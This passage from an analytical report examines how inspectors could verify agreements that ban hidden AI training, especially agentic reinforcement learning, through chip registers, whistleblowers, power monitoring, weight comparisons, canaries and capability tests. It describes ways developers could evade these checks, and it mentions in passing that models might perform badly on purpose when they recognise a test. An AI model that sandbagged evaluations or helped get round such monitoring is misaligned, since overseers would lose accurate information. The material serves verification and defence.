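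Sensors are therefore best at ruling out large hidden runs. Baker and colleagues write that small uses could hide within the sensors' margins of error. Sensors also depend on the checks of subgoal 1.A, since a power meter shows that a chip was busy but not whether it was doing the declared work.

### Chips outside the known data centres

All these calculations start from a list of chips. If the developer has 10,000 unlisted chips in another building, a verifier can account for all the computation in the known data centres and still miss a forbidden run there.

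*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it until it is destroyed. They could start immediately with low-tech methods for chips in known data centres, such as counting them on site and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Remote methods would need more secure chips. One remote method measures how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers in known places.

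Searching for buildings is less reliable because developers can spread one training run over many sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) deliberately assumes that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Satellite images, financial audits and information from suppliers can still expose some hidden sites. Evading one of these methods might involve more people and companies, any of which could reveal the project.

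Chips sold before tracking begins are a lasting weakness. In 2023, Shavit wrote that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places unknown to any government. These chips set a lower limit on the size of training run that his system can reliably detect. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that about 500,000 H100 chips shipped in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. The detection limit will fall as old chips wear out or become too slow to be useful.

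### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects also need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people in the developer's contributor list for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A hidden project might also involve the people who build, supply or maintain a data centre. Any of these people could report the project, so evidence from personnel can be relevant to all four subgoals.

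Baker and colleagues describe a whistleblower programme in which the developer regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the Verifier has secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the developer cannot tell who reported something. Employees may notice that a declaration is wrong even if they don't know that a violation has taken place. An engineer who reads that her cluster spent March on supervised training might remember that it was running a simulated web shop. The programme would let employees compare declarations with what they know, while restricting what else they may disclose.

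Interviews can reveal information even when the interviewee wants to hide it. Inspectors could ask several people the same questions and look for contradictions. National intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the developer's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies.

These methods need no new technology. Whistleblower programmes are common in other fields, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. AI still lacks an agreement that gives inspectors access to staff and protects staff who speak to them.

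The effectiveness of personnel-based methods depends on how many people know about the violation. If each person independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 78% for 50 people but only 14% for five. This calculation favors the Verifier, because a government that plans a violation will choose loyal people and watch them. Baker and colleagues consider personnel-based methods unlikely to be robust against small-scale uses of advanced models, which need few people. These methods could also become less effective as AI systems take over engineering work. As a partial replacement, Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them.

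### The objection that verification reveals secrets

Developers and states will worry that inspections expose model weights, algorithms and military uses of AI. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

The usual reply is that the Verifier needs to know very little. A hash reveals almost nothing about the weights it identifies, and a receipt can show that a total is below a limit without revealing the total. When the Verifier has to analyse confidential data, it could do so in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The Verifier supplies and secures the computers inside, while the developer controls everything that leaves the building. The cluster can take in full files and output perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". Similarly, in nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state accompany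 inspectors to protect confidential information.

This reply is convincing for simple numerical rules, but less so for the questions that a tool-only agreement raises. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip can keep low-level records private only if it can check the rule automatically. Software might recognise a reward term in a loss function, but a person may have to judge whether a dataset of supposed human demonstrations came from an agent. For such cases, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative of the Verifier could study the records in a supervised room and take away only what they can remember. An AI auditor might eventually do this instead, since its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Neither arrangement is as private as an automatic check.

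### The objections on cost and time

Putting sensors and taps on every data-centre chip would require making and installing millions of devices. Fitting one device to each server rack instead would be much cheaper but would increase the margin of error. The two sides would also have to build trusted clusters. Each snapshot may also hold up training, with every chip in the run waiting while one of them saves its weights.

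Inspections are comparatively cheap if the goal is to catch very large runs. Shavit's 232 inspectors would be a small organisation relative to the industry they monitored. Baker and colleagues add that costs could fall if an agreement required monitoring of only the largest clusters.

Time may be a greater obstacle than money. According to Harack and colleagues, states could not verify an agreement to regulate computations in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their proposed scheme needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared data centre that all sides have checked. Baker and colleagues reported in early 2025 that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no work. States that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely mainly on physical inspections, chip registers and personnel.

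### The objection that a monitoring system invites abuse

A system that can monitor what every chip is doing could help a government spy on companies or citizens. If the hardware can also switch chips off, whoever controls it could disable a rival's data centres. Monitoring devices might contain hidden functions, and interviews could turn into interrogations. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could misuse them.

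Proposed safeguards include publishing the designs for monitoring devices, letting each side take apart a random sample to check that the devices match the designs, and requiring several states to approve software updates or shutdowns. Petrie and colleagues think the best protection, at least at first, is to use the hardware only for verification, with no way to force an update on its owner. This reduces the danger of remote shutdown, but governments would have to enforce the agreement by other means.

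The designs by Shavit and by Baker and colleagues also protect privacy by not monitoring small-scale computing, but a tool-only agreement without exemptions would cover small runs too. Its drafters could exempt runs below a minimum size, or keep the ban absolute and accept that inspectors can verify it only for larger runs. Extending the monitoring to smaller clusters would close part of the gap, but it would also bring the intrusion that these designs try to avoid.

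## Would an undeclared reinforcement learning run show up in computing records or in the model?

A hidden run of agentic reinforcement learning uses chips and produces weights, so an inspector could look for signs of it in both. Whether computing records reveal the run depends largely on its size.

### How much computing reinforcement learning takes

Developers rarely publish this figure, but DeepSeek did in the supplement to the journal version of its DeepSeek-R1 report. The work took about 147,000 chip-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, and cost about $294,000. The experiment that used only reinforcement learning took 101,000 of those hours, training DeepSeek-R1 itself took 41,000, and preparing supervised data took 5,000. Training DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same base model, had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, so this later work added only about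 5%.

Reinforcement learning may now take a much larger share of training compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, though it gave no number of operations. No public estimates of training compute appear to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026.

Baker and colleagues aim to verify activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At the low end, 2,000 chips for two months would be 120,000 chip-days. DeepSeek's 147,000 chip-hours are about 6,100 chip-days, or 5% of that low-end figure, and its reinforcement learning ran on 512 chips for less than 12 days in total. A monitoring system built for that larger scale could miss a run like this.

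How large a run appears also depends on whether the inspector measures operations or time. The model makes one forward pass to write each token of a rollout. Learning from that token takes another forward pass and a backward pass, which requires about twice as much computation as a forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The common procedure described in *CTRL* (2026) adds one more forward pass, through a reference model. Writing the rollouts therefore accounts for about one-fifth of the operations, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that it takes up most of the time.

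Rollouts are slow partly because a model writes one token at a time and partly because some answers are very long. In one of *CTRL*'s experiments, the median answer had 8,519 tokens, and 19.1% of answers reached the limit of about 16,000. A batch is complete only when its last answer is finished. Rollouts will therefore account for a much larger share of chip-hours than of operations.

### Finding a small run in a large fleet

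A run of 10²³ operations is a reasonable test case. At the full speed that Shavit assumes, the 41,000 hours for DeepSeek-R1 could have supplied at most 1.5 × 10²³ operations. His inspection formula, with a fleet of 100,000 chips and his other values unchanged, gives:

- 10²³ operations take 1,157 chip-days, which is the work of 3.2 chips for a year.
- These chips are 0.0032% of the fleet, and each has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot at the end of a month.
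- A random inspection therefore finds a snapshot from the run with a probability of about 0.0030%.
- For a 90% chance of detection, the Verifier needs log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00003), or about 76,000, inspections a year.

That is about a hundred times as many as for the run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in Shavit's table. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this one fleet would occupy 76 inspectors.

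A faster run is easier to detect. To finish within ten days, a developer would have to use 116 chips at once, and about 3,100 inspections in the following month would give a 90% chance of detection. The slower run requires about 6,300 inspections every month.

Frontier reinforcement learning may already be large enough to find. By the same formula, the Verifier would need about 1,500 inspections a year if a developer spent 5% of a 10²⁶-operation training budget on it, and about 150 if the developer spent half. Compute accounting gains less from larger runs than inspection does. Even the larger of these runs, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, would take only 1.6% of what the fleet could do in a year at full speed, and an estimate based on power use or utilisation can easily be wrong by that much. A developer breaking the agreement may also settle for a much smaller run than those at the frontier.

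Snapshots could also expose undeclared reinforcement learning on chips that never carry out a training step. Shavit notes that firmware could record the weights of a model in use in much the same way as those of a model in training. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generate rollouts hold the latest weights, which change after every update. A snapshot from one of these chips would probably match neither a certified model nor any declared checkpoint.

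### Why rollouts resemble ordinary use of a model

A model does the same work when it generates a rollout as when it answers a customer. It processes a prompt, produces tokens and perhaps calls a tool.

The two kinds of work can share machines. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system for agentic reinforcement learning that runs rollouts on spare capacity in chips that are serving users. *RLBoost* (2025) uses cheap rented machines outside the training cluster, which the cloud company can take back at any time. An inspector at either site would see language models responding to prompts. The developer could truthfully declare this work as inference, so the inspector would have to ask what the developer does with the answers.

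#### New weights arriving from elsewhere

A company that serves customers can load a model once and use it for weeks, but reinforcement learning requires regularly sending new weights to the machines that write rollouts. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a full copy is 200 gigabytes. Chaudhry's GRPO runs collected new samples 300 times, and sending a full copy that many times would total 60 terabytes. Ordinary prompts and answers are tiny by comparison, so this traffic should stand out.

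However, developers have good commercial reasons to send less data. ROSE's transfers between clusters can take up to 145 seconds even over fast connections. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sends only what has changed, which makes each transfer 32 to 54 times smaller, or up to about 100 times smaller with compression, without changing the training results. At the highest compression, the 60 terabytes would shrink to about 600 gigabytes. An inspector who sets an alarm for large transfers should therefore base the limit on compressed updates.

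The slow outside connections that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes would not stop every such run either. They would keep groups of, for example, 128 chips from working together on a large training run, but a run of 10²³ operations might need only one group. At full speed, 128 of Shavit's chips could finish that run in nine days if the model fits into their memory.

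#### Scores and repeated prompts

Logs of prompts and answers may provide better clues. Because the developer collects several answers to each prompt, the same shopping instruction might appear 16 times within a few minutes, each time with a different random seed. A program then scores the answers, and no customer receives them. Safety tests and product evaluations can produce the same pattern, so the inspector has to trace where the scores go. In an evaluation they end up in a report, whereas in reinforcement learning they are used to calculate an update or select training data.

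A developer might leave rollouts out of the logs and process them in the same batches as customers' requests. The exact re-runs that Cankaya proposes could expose this, because the number of requests in a batch usually affects how the chips round their results. But the re-runs could miss some rollouts, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results, and batch size stopped making a difference when the model read inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens.

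### What power and current can reveal

Several studies from 2026 tested whether an inspector can recognise training from physical measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, in use and in training, and of 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

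The clearest sign of training was the optimiser's update of the weights, a step that inference doesn't have. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

Rahman and Tajdari instead used the chips' own readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second on nine types of chip, and reached 98.2% accuracy. When developers disguised training in ways new to the classifier, detection fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected their hardest disguise 48 to 88% of the time, but adding a rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%. Another advantage of the external probe is that the developer cannot falsify its readings through software.

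Neither study lists reinforcement learning among its training runs, so its visibility has to be inferred from how the methods work. A machine that only generates rollouts doesn't update the weights, so even a perfect classifier would report inference. The machines that do update the weights should look like they are running any other training. The classifier would catch a developer who had declared those machines as inference machines, but not one who had declared permitted supervised fine-tuning. These methods are therefore most useful at sites where the agreement allows no training at all.

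#### Continuous monitoring of a single chip

When rollouts and updates alternate on the same chip, the inspector needs a monitor that can detect short bursts of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes one that learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 hidden training episodes, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

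At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to look for alarms that recur on the same chips or appear on many connected chips at once. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, so the false alarm rate in a real data centre could be quite different.

The monitor also depends on good recordings of permitted work. In one test, Kimpson left recordings of the idle chip out of the data that taught the monitor what was normal, but used them when setting the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work, so nothing appeared to be wrong. An inspector can guard against this by testing the monitor on known training. The working monitor flagged 100% of it, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. This test does not catch every fault, so inspectors also need to know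 what the chip was doing while they made the recordings.

#### One meter for a whole building

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines a simpler arrangement, with one power meter for a whole facility. In large-scale training, all the chips calculate and then exchange results together, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The paper's method follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run.

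A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate means about three false alarms a day. The method therefore combines the evidence from many periods. For each period, it calculates p, the share of comparison recordings without the main training run that look at least as suspicious, and converts it to

e = 1 / (2√p).

The method multiplies these values through the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A period with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row give 3,125 and trigger the alarm. An ordinary period with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7, which lowers it. Of 2,000 simulated days without the main run, 3 ended in a false alarm. Against the most effective disguise tested, the method still flagged 87% of runs within a day, and in small-scale tests that disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

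This meter might miss reinforcement learning even if nobody tried to disguise it. The detection method searches for a rhythm of roughly one cycle per second, and long rollouts can separate one set of updates from the next by minutes. The updates themselves may still show the rhythm, but nobody appears to have tested how well a facility meter would detect it. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that some ordinary inference, such as large batches of evaluations, can have a similar rhythm.

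#### Amounts and purposes

An inspector can also use power records to assess how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows, though a small reinforcement learning run may fall below that limit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between training and inference may also become less useful as a basis for rules, because developers can increasingly improve results by using more computation when a model answers. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, since much of its computation is inference.

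To tell reinforcement learning from supervised training, an inspector needs information about the calculation itself, such as the hardware receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose. Such hardware could support claims that certain workloads were not run, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) limits those claims to "significant" workloads. A tool-only agreement may forbid runs too small to count as significant.

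### What reinforcement learning changes in the weights

If chip records are missing or incomplete, the inspector may still have the finished model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged, even when the developer lets it change all of them. The compression in *SparseRL-Sync* fits this finding. Its list of changes is 32 to 54 times smaller than the full model, which would hardly be possible if most stored weights changed at every update.

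An inspector who has a model's weights from before and after a declared training stage could count how many changed. If the developer declared long supervised training but only a small fraction of the weights had changed, the inspector would have a reason to re-run that stage.

The pattern is only a hint, because small updates of any kind can produce it. Chips often store weights in a 16-bit format in which the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so an update of 0.0001 would not change a stored weight of 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning with a low learning rate could also leave many weights unchanged.

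Later training can also hide the pattern. If a developer follows reinforcement learning with supervised training that changes nearly every weight, comparing the first and last checkpoints will show widespread change. A distilled student's weights never went through reinforcement learning, so we have no reason to expect the pattern in them.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

The unchanged weights are more useful for finding out where a model came from. Suppose inspectors discover an unregistered model B on a sampled chip and compare a million randomly chosen positions in its weights with the same positions in certified weights A. In this invented example, two unrelated models might match by chance at 1% of positions, or 10,000, so coincidence would not plausibly explain a match at 800,000.

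This test adds to the distance measure of Jia and colleagues, which shows how close two models are. A large number of exact matches also shows that most of the weights have not changed.

The comparison has limits:

- It requires B's weights, so it cannot tell inspectors that B exists.
- It assumes that both models have the same architecture, number format and order of units. If B uses a compressed format, inspectors first have to convert A in the same way.
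- Like a small distance, a match does not show which model came first.
- A match does not show what kind of training separated them.

Long further training could remove most of the exact matches while leaving the models fairly close, so inspectors should use both measures. Neither measure would link a distilled student to its teacher if the student started from different weights. Inspectors would then have to compare the models' answers or trace the training data.

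### Behavioral Canaries

Inspectors could also prepare a test before any training happens. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) designed one to detect whether a company violates its own policy by using customers' private documents in reinforcement learning. A canary is a marker placed in data to reveal whether someone has used that data.

The auditor acts as a customer and works in three steps:

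1. It uploads documents that contain a rare marker and asks questions about them.
2. It gives better ratings to answers with an unusual style, such as a certain sequence of emojis, but only when the document contains the marker.
3. After the company has trained a new model, the auditor checks whether the marker makes that style more likely in answers about new documents.

If the company trained on the documents along with the ratings, the model should have learned part of the connection. The auditor measures

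s = E[ log p(m | d′, q) − log p(m | d, q) ],

where m is the unusual pattern, q a question, d a document, and d′ the same document with the marker. The function p gives the probability that the model will write the pattern at a fixed point near the start of its answer. The auditor therefore needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some companies provide to customers.

The effect was small. On RepliQA, a collection of questions about documents, s was about 0.08, meaning the marker made the pattern about 8% more likely. The reward model, which had learned directly from the ratings, had a much stronger preference, but only 17 to 23% of it reached the final model.

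For each of two tasks, Chen and colleagues trained 100 models, half with the documents and half without. Marked examples made up 1% of the training data.

| Task | Violations detected | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents (RepliQA) | 67% | 10% |
| Meeting summaries (QMSUM) | 60% | 10% |

The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 33% to 77% for the detection rate on RepliQA. The experiments used models with only about 2 billion weights. The signal disappeared when the share of marked examples fell below 0.1%, so the method works only if enough of them survive the company's filtering. Reinforcement learning datasets often contain tens of thousands of examples. A determined auditor could supply 1% of a dataset of 31,000, which is 310 examples.

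For a tool-only agreement, the most important limitation is that both groups of models in the comparison went through reinforcement learning and differed only in whether the training included the documents. The test can therefore show which data a company used, but not whether it did reinforcement learning at all. A company that trains a hidden agent in its own simulated web shop would not use the auditor's documents, so the test would find nothing.

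An inspector might adapt the idea by placing markers in public collections of agent tasks. Chen and colleagues believe their approach could extend to other kinds of interaction data but have not tested this. A positive result would still need investigation, because a model could also learn the pattern from supervised training on answers that contain it.

They also did not test whether the signal survives later training or distillation. A signal this weak could easily fade if a developer kept training on a lot of unmarked data. A student model would probably learn it only if the teacher's outputs included enough examples of the marker and the pattern together.

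### What tests of agentic ability add

A direct way to test a model is to give it long tasks, such as repairing software or buying a product in a simulated shop. A high score matters for an agreement that limits what models can do. It is weaker evidence of how the developer trained the model, because distillation, training on successful rollouts or good surrounding software could also explain it.

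Tests are more informative when inspectors compare neighbouring checkpoints. If the declared training between two checkpoints consisted of medical texts, but the later one was much better at multi-page purchases, the inspector would have good reason to re-run that part of the transcript. The inspector should give both checkpoints the same tools, instructions and number of attempts.

A low score does not show that agentic reinforcement learning never took place. The run may have been short or unsuccessful, or it may have trained a skill that the test does not cover. The developer may have later trained the model to refuse such tasks. Some models might also perform badly on purpose when they recognise a test. A test of the certified model also provides no information about a separate copy that the developer has hidden.

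Small improvements are also hard to measure. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate from 40% to 45%. On 100 tasks, chance can easily produce a difference of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the inspector would need to test each checkpoint on about 1,500 tasks. An ordinary test would probably miss this run, even though a ban on all agentic reinforcement learning would cover it.

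Further training can sometimes reveal skills that a simple test misses. Shavit includes tests in which the examiner fine-tunes the model on a task. An inspector could see whether a suspect model learns to use the web shop much faster than comparable models. Fast learning would suggest that the model already had some of the skills, but again would not show where it got them.

### How often a positive result would be right

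Any of these tests can produce false alarms, and their importance depends on how common violations are. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 models, and developers trained 2% of them in breach of the agreement. The test detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant models:

- Of the 20 models in breach, the test flags 19.
- Of the 980 compliant models, it flags 49.
- Of the 68 flagged models, 19 are in breach, which is about 28%.

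Even with a 95% detection rate, more than two-thirds of the test's accusations would be wrong. Behavioral Canaries had a 67% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate on RepliQA, and at those rates the share of correct accusations would fall to 12%. Chen and colleagues report that 87% of accusations were correct for the same test because half the models in their experiment were violators.

A flag should therefore lead to a closer examination instead of an immediate penalty. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, a model that failed both would have about an 88% chance of being in breach. Two tests of agentic ability would not be independent, because a compliant model with unusually strong skills could fail both for the same reason. A better second step would be to combine different kinds of evidence, for example by asking for the model's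 full transcript and inspecting the chips that produced it.
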